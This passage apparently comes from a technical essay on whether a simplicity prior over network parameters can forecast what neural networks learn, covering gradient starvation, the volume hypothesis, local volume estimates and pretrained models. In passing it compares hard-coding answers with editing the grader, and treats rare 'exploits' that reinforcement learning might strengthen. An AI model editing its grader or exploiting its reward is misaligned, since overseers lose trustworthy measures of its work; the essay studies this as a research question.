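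That prediction is correct. Early in training, both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √d, or 10 for 100 inputs. The network then keeps the shortcut, whereas a searcher that required a perfect rule would discard it at the first exception and go on to the pair. As the network grows more confident, the training signal for XOR weakens. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all the others, even after enough training to have learned XOR if there were no shortcut.

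With more exceptions, their simulated networks did learn XOR, from around step 500, but didn't forget the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in one feature and some in the other. In an idealised version with one neuron, XOR grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium. This is 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.091 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. Making the exceptions 100 times rarer slows the learning of XOR by a factor of about 29, although its description is just as short as before.

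### Could a better prior absorb these cases?

One defence of search cost is that these examples measure length in the wrong language. The bits came from counting formulas or sets of inputs, not from the network's prior. A prior suited to the architecture could give the full parity a long code and the staircase a short one. But this defence is circular if we infer the prior from what the network learns first, so we have to calculate it before training.

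Leap is one candidate, since we can work it out from the target alone. Another is the *gradient alignment* of Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, which is the average squared difference, over random starting weights, between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for coin-flip labels. If it is exponentially small, training on the true labels is almost identical to training on coin flips, and the network learns nothing useful. For the full parity, alignment shrinks exponentially when the starting weights are normally distributed but much more slowly when they are ±1, so it correctly separates the two cases.

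A suitable prior would also have to differ between architectures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained simple layered networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parities of about half the input bits. The Transformers coped better with noisy labels, while the layered networks learned complex parities better given plenty of data. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain all of the difference.

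Paren doubled a Transformer's width and training steps and raised the number of training examples from 8,000 to 240,000, but the Transformer did worse. It made only about 21 passes over each example, down from about 320, and its accuracy was low even on the training examples. Scaling the training steps with the data reduced this effect but didn't remove it. A prior that depends only on the network and the target couldn't predict that more data would have this effect.

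Random labels are a harder problem for the defence, because no prior can give most of them short codes. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁹⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, or one in 1,024, can have a code of 990 bits or less. A random set of labels therefore almost certainly takes more than 990 bits under any prior, yet a large enough network can fit it easily.

A defender could reply that the labels are part of the learner's input. A short program can read and store them, so their conditional description length is close to zero, and gradient descent is itself a fairly short program that does this. This repeats the earlier reply that Levin search will eventually try any method of learning, and it has the same weakness. It explains how the network can fit the labels, but it doesn't predict what the network will do with new inputs or which features it will learn first.

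Explaining gradient starvation requires a prior that changes during training. The XOR rule is the same whether or not the data contain a shortcut, so a fixed prior gives it the same length in both cases. How long the network takes to learn the rule depends on which other features the data contain, how strong they are and what the network has already learned.

The closest thing to such a forecast so far covers only simple cases. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace a two-layer network with a few equations that they can solve. Each input has a variance γ, which measures how widely its values spread. For a target that is the product of inputs i and j, the equations give a learning time proportional to

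1/√(γᵢγⱼ).

If both inputs' variances are a quarter as large, learning takes four times as long, though naming the inputs takes the same number of bits. The equations also predict that, other things being equal, the network learns the square of one input √2 times as fast as the product of two different inputs. Real networks matched this closely, and on short staircases their error fell in steps at roughly the predicted times.

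Turnbull and colleagues were surprised by the agreement because they hadn't rigorously derived their equations from the network's. The equations treat all neurons alike and are less accurate on targets where it matters that neurons specialise in different inputs.

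## Whether a network's parameters define a usable prior

We can get a prior from an untrained network. If we set its parameters at random, it computes some function, and certain functions turn up far more often than others. We can define the prior probability P(f) of a function f as the share of random parameter draws that produce it.

For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs and two weights, w₁ and w₂, which we draw independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the sums are w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂.

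| Outputs for the three inputs | When it happens | Share of draws | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both weights are positive | 1/4 | 2 |
| 000 | Both weights are negative | 1/4 | 2 |
| 101, 100, 011, 010 | The weights have opposite signs | 1/8 each | 3 |
| 110, 001 | Never | 0 | Infinite |

The bits follow from the form of the neuron and the distribution of its weights, and we can work them out before any training. The attempt to rescue search cost then has two premises and a conclusion:

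1. Random parameters produce simple functions much more often than complex ones.
2. Among the functions that fit the training data, training finds each one roughly in proportion to its share of random draws.
3. So −log₂ P(f) measures how obvious f is to the network.

Together, the two premises are close to what researchers call the *volume hypothesis*, since the share of draws that produce a function is the volume that function occupies in parameter space.

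### Random networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a small network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. A function assigns one output to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

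The actual draws were extremely uneven. The r-th most common function had a probability of about

1/(88.7 · r),

which gives 6.5 bits for the most common function and 16.4 bits for the thousandth. If the pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

To measure complexity, the researchers compressed each list of outputs with a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general bound for simple maps from inputs to outputs,

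P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants for the network. The bound rules out common complex functions, but it allows simple functions to be rare. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula, much like the one Feldman used for his amoebas, and with how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. The parity of all the inputs is as sensitive as a function can be, so this prior should give it a long code despite its short description. A defender of search cost needs exactly that correction.

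Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result in *Deep lifts* that helps explain the bias. Suppose a small ReLU network, with w neurons in each of its d layers, can explain the data. We can build it into a large network with W neurons in each of D layers. In each layer, w neurons carry out the small network's computation, and we have to fix roughly wW weights so that the other neurons don't affect them. The weights into the other neurons can take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, we fix only about 1% of each layer's weights, so a function that needs few neurons has an enormous number of large networks that compute it.

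They then consider a learner that picks uniformly among all large networks that fit n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error rate is at most about

wdWD/n.

For D = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has at least nine million weights. The guarantee also holds when some training labels are wrong. Nobody could run this learner in practice, so the theorem supports the first premise but doesn't show what gradient descent does.

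### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for simple functions may still be too weak to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

2^((1 − α)K).

With α = 1 the two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With α = 0.8, functions of 100 bits are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of 50 bits, even though each one is far less likely.

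Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the prior. They used ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs and the S-shaped activation function tanh. When they drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the probability was spread almost evenly across levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions held most of the total probability because there were so many more of them.

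They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label the rest, so the training data alone don't determine the correct labels. The networks with the stronger bias did much better on simple targets, and usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the others usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

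The researchers could also predict how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs gets m training examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so they estimated

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))ᵐ,

where ε(K) is the error of the best functions with complexity K. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.12% chance of fitting 64 examples. It needs to be about 850 times as likely as the correct function under the prior to have an equal chance of being the result. The predictions captured the main trends in what the trained networks learned. This is the strongest support for using the prior to forecast, because it comes from untrained networks and the forecast changes correctly when the prior does.

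### Does training follow the prior?

The second premise compares training with *guess and check*, which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. This method returns a function f that fits data S with probability

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Suppose we tell the single neuron that the output for (1,0) is 1. Three functions remain, 111, 101 and 100, with a total probability of 1/2. Their probabilities double to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each saves one bit. Data remove functions but never change the order of those that remain.

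In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. They counted how often the networks arrived at each function, identifying functions by their labels on a test set. They then compared these counts with estimates of P(f | S) from an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two correlated closely for several architectures, data sets and versions of SGD, while P(f | S) varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. There were still differences that depended on settings such as batch size, which the researchers call second-order effects.

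Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. With very few training examples, the networks they found did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. They concluded that gradient descent isn't needed to explain why networks generalise.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in that comparison. They repeated it with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method. When every starting weight came from the range −1 to 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard range, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed about the same.

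Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so SGD effectively stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues to move the boundary between the classes away from the training images. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These already fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD improved nearly all of them on new images. The networks that generalise best, which SGD can find, must therefore occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data.

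Widening the networks helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check, so the improvement came from the optimiser. Adding layers lowered accuracy for guess and check and either lowered it or left it unchanged for SGD, which suggests that the architecture caused the drop. These comparisons used at most a few dozen images because guess and check becomes exponentially slower with more examples. Deeper networks may well do better with more data.

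The gap between the two methods may also depend on the amount of data. When each weight in a network can take only two values, researchers can estimate volumes without finding every network by chance. In these networks, the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) calls the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

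These results can all be right. A correlation over hundreds of orders of magnitude can hold even if the probabilities of the most likely functions are off by a factor of 10 or 100. Such errors hardly matter for explaining why networks generalise at all, but they matter a great deal for search cost, because a factor of 100 is 6.6 bits, and hard-coding and editing the grader were only 6 bits apart.

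### Measuring a volume too small to sample

Drawing parameters at random will never produce a trained language model in practice, so we can't estimate its probability by counting draws. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network and measure how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes. They define a region containing every parameter setting that we can reach in a straight line from the trained one while the average KL divergence from the original outputs stays below a small limit. The *local volume* is the probability that a random draw lands in this region.

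To estimate the volume, the researchers pick random directions and measure the distance r to the edge in each. With n parameters and a uniform distribution, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, which is very hard to estimate because the power is so high. With 1,000 parameters, a direction that reaches 10% further than the others counts 10⁴¹ times as much, so a sample that misses the longest directions misses nearly all the volume. The researchers used importance sampling to favour directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which raised the estimates considerably. The method is still far more likely to underestimate the volume than to greatly overestimate it.

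The estimated probability of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, from random starting weights is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. Listing every parameter at the usual 32 bits would take fewer. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or random starting weights are a poor code for a trained language model, and quite possibly both.

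Even an exact measurement of local volume would cover only one of the regions of parameter space where a function occurs. In a layer of 40 neurons, we can swap the neurons around, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. There are 40! ways to order them, or about 2¹⁵⁹, so the function can take up to 159 fewer bits per layer than we would calculate from the local volume alone. This matters less when we compare networks of the same architecture, because most of the factor cancels.

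Comparisons of local volume have worked reasonably well. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and another with an extra term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second did worse on new images and had a smaller local volume. They could detect the smaller volume even with training images on which the two networks behaved alike. However, the second network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the first network's only after about 30,000 steps. Individual volume estimates also vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so the method can't distinguish a 6-bit strategy from a 12-bit one.

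### How quickly the volume shrinks

A related measure asks how fast the volume shrinks as we tolerate less error. Let V(c) be the volume near a trained network where the loss is within c of its minimum. For small c,

V(c) ≈ c^λ,

apart from factors that change slowly. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. Taking logarithms, each halving of c adds λ bits to the description of the region.

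Two invented losses show what it captures. Both have two parameters, which we draw uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Where it is zero | λ | Share of draws with loss below 0.0001 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | At one point | 1 | 0.0079% | 13.6 |
| (w₁w₂)² | Anywhere on either axis | 1/2 | 5.6% | 4.2 |

The first loss is a bowl. A bowl with N parameters always has λ = N/2, because every parameter has to be about right. With the second loss, one parameter hardly matters when the other is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross that stretches to the edges of the square. The point where its arms meet is a *singularity*. Many of a neural network's parameters can cancel or replace one another, which creates similar points in many more dimensions. *Singular learning theory* is the branch of statistics that studies how such points affect learning. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the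 fuller formula for V(c), including a logarithmic factor that applies to the cross.

The local learning coefficient doesn't give the total number of bits, because two regions can shrink at the same rate and still differ greatly in size, so Scherlis and Belrose preferred to estimate the volume itself. Their volumes shrank as they would for an ordinary bowl, with an exponent of N/2, whereas studies of the coefficient find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from measuring changes in behaviour instead of loss, or from using a normal distribution over the parameters.

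### Programs as points in a landscape

Solomonoff and Levin assigned probabilities to programs, while the parameter prior assigns them to functions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) connects the two. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a table of exact instructions. Murfet and Troiani allow each instruction to be noisy, so a machine might write a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. The tables then form a smooth space in which we can move gradually from one program to another, much as we can with a network's parameters.

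They define a loss on this space that measures how badly a noisy machine predicts the data. The slope of this loss is zero at each exact program. The shape of the loss around a program depends on how errors in different instructions combine to affect the output. Roughly speaking, the loss is flatter around a program that often gives the right answer despite a faulty instruction than around one that fails at the first error.

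Two programs can make identical predictions even though the parameter space around each has a different shape, so a learner that weighs parameters by Bayes' rule can prefer one to the other. Program length alone doesn't capture this difference, and neither does P(f), which sums over every way to compute the same function. But the result concerns noisy Turing machines and ideal Bayesian learning, and doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network has the same preference.

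### The path that training takes

Volume measures where networks could end up but doesn't account for how training gets there. The parities and competing features from the previous section show how much the path of training can matter.

Scherlis and Belrose have a good reply, which is to separate the two influences. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space that both fit the training data. Then

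log(P_A/P_B) = log(V_A/V_B) + log(ρ_A/ρ_B).

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and V is the probability that a random draw lands there. The density ρ is P divided by V, so it measures how much training favours the region relative to its volume. At the start of training every density is 1, so P depends only on volume. The hypothesis can still hold if the training path has some effect, provided the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end.

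If A has 2⁴⁰ times the volume of B and training favours B by a factor of 2¹⁰, A is still 2³⁰ times as likely as B. This argument is weaker when the volumes are close. Suppose a tenth of the networks that fit the data, by volume, generalise well, and training finds one of these nine times out of ten. The odds of generalising well would be 1 to 9 based on volume alone, but are actually 9 to 1, so the training path changes them by a factor of 81, or 6.3 bits. Scherlis and Belrose themselves think that training probably doesn't sample networks in exact proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that it does so between separate low-loss regions than within each one.

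We could avoid the problem by measuring the share of *starting* parameters from which training arrives at f. This share accounts for the path training takes, but in general we can find it only by training many networks, and then it is no longer a forecast. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that it may be possible to estimate the share near a given starting point from how small changes to that point affect the trained network.

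We also can't infer how long learning takes from volume, since networks quickly fit random labels that almost no random draw of parameters would match. So even if the prior correctly predicts which function a network learns, we can't calculate how long learning it takes by dividing a time by P(f).

### The choice of parameters and starting weights

The prior depends on how we parameterize the functions and which distribution we draw the parameters from. In the experiments with tanh networks, a larger spread of starting weights was enough to make complex functions dominate. We can answer this objection in the same way as the one about the choice of programming language, because the architecture and starting distribution are facts about the particular network.

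That reply doesn't cover Peleg and Hein's results. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of their ReLU networks by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged. The two ranges of starting weights therefore gave the same prior over classifiers, but SGD's accuracy differed by almost 13 percentage points between them. A prior over classifiers that depends only on random draws can't explain this difference. A defender would have to include the optimiser in describing the searcher and use the share of starting points instead of the volume.

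The optimiser also affects how much the parameterisation matters. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods such as Adam partly undo the uneven mapping from parameters to functions, and so lose some of the advantage that simple functions get from occupying more volume in parameter space. They offer this as a possible reason such methods often generalise worse than plain SGD.

### Models that have already learned

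Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from parameters shaped by pretraining. A strategy that randomly drawn parameters would very rarely produce, such as a standard sorting program, can therefore be one of the model's most common responses. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the bias toward simplicity in untrained networks.

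We could replace the random starting distribution with one centred on the pretrained parameters. The prior of a behaviour would then be the share of small random changes to those parameters that produce it. Unlike sampling from the model, this could distinguish between two equally rare exploits, one that a small parameter change would make common and another that would require changes throughout the network. The first should be easier for training to reinforce, even though both have the same number of bits under the starting policy.

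To turn this into a forecast, we'd have to decide how large the random changes should be. With no changes we'd still have the starting policy, and very large ones would destroy what the model has learned. Scherlis and Belrose speculate that local volume on a narrow set of prompts, such as mathematics problems, might show how difficult those problems are for a model. So far, exposure has been the better predictor.
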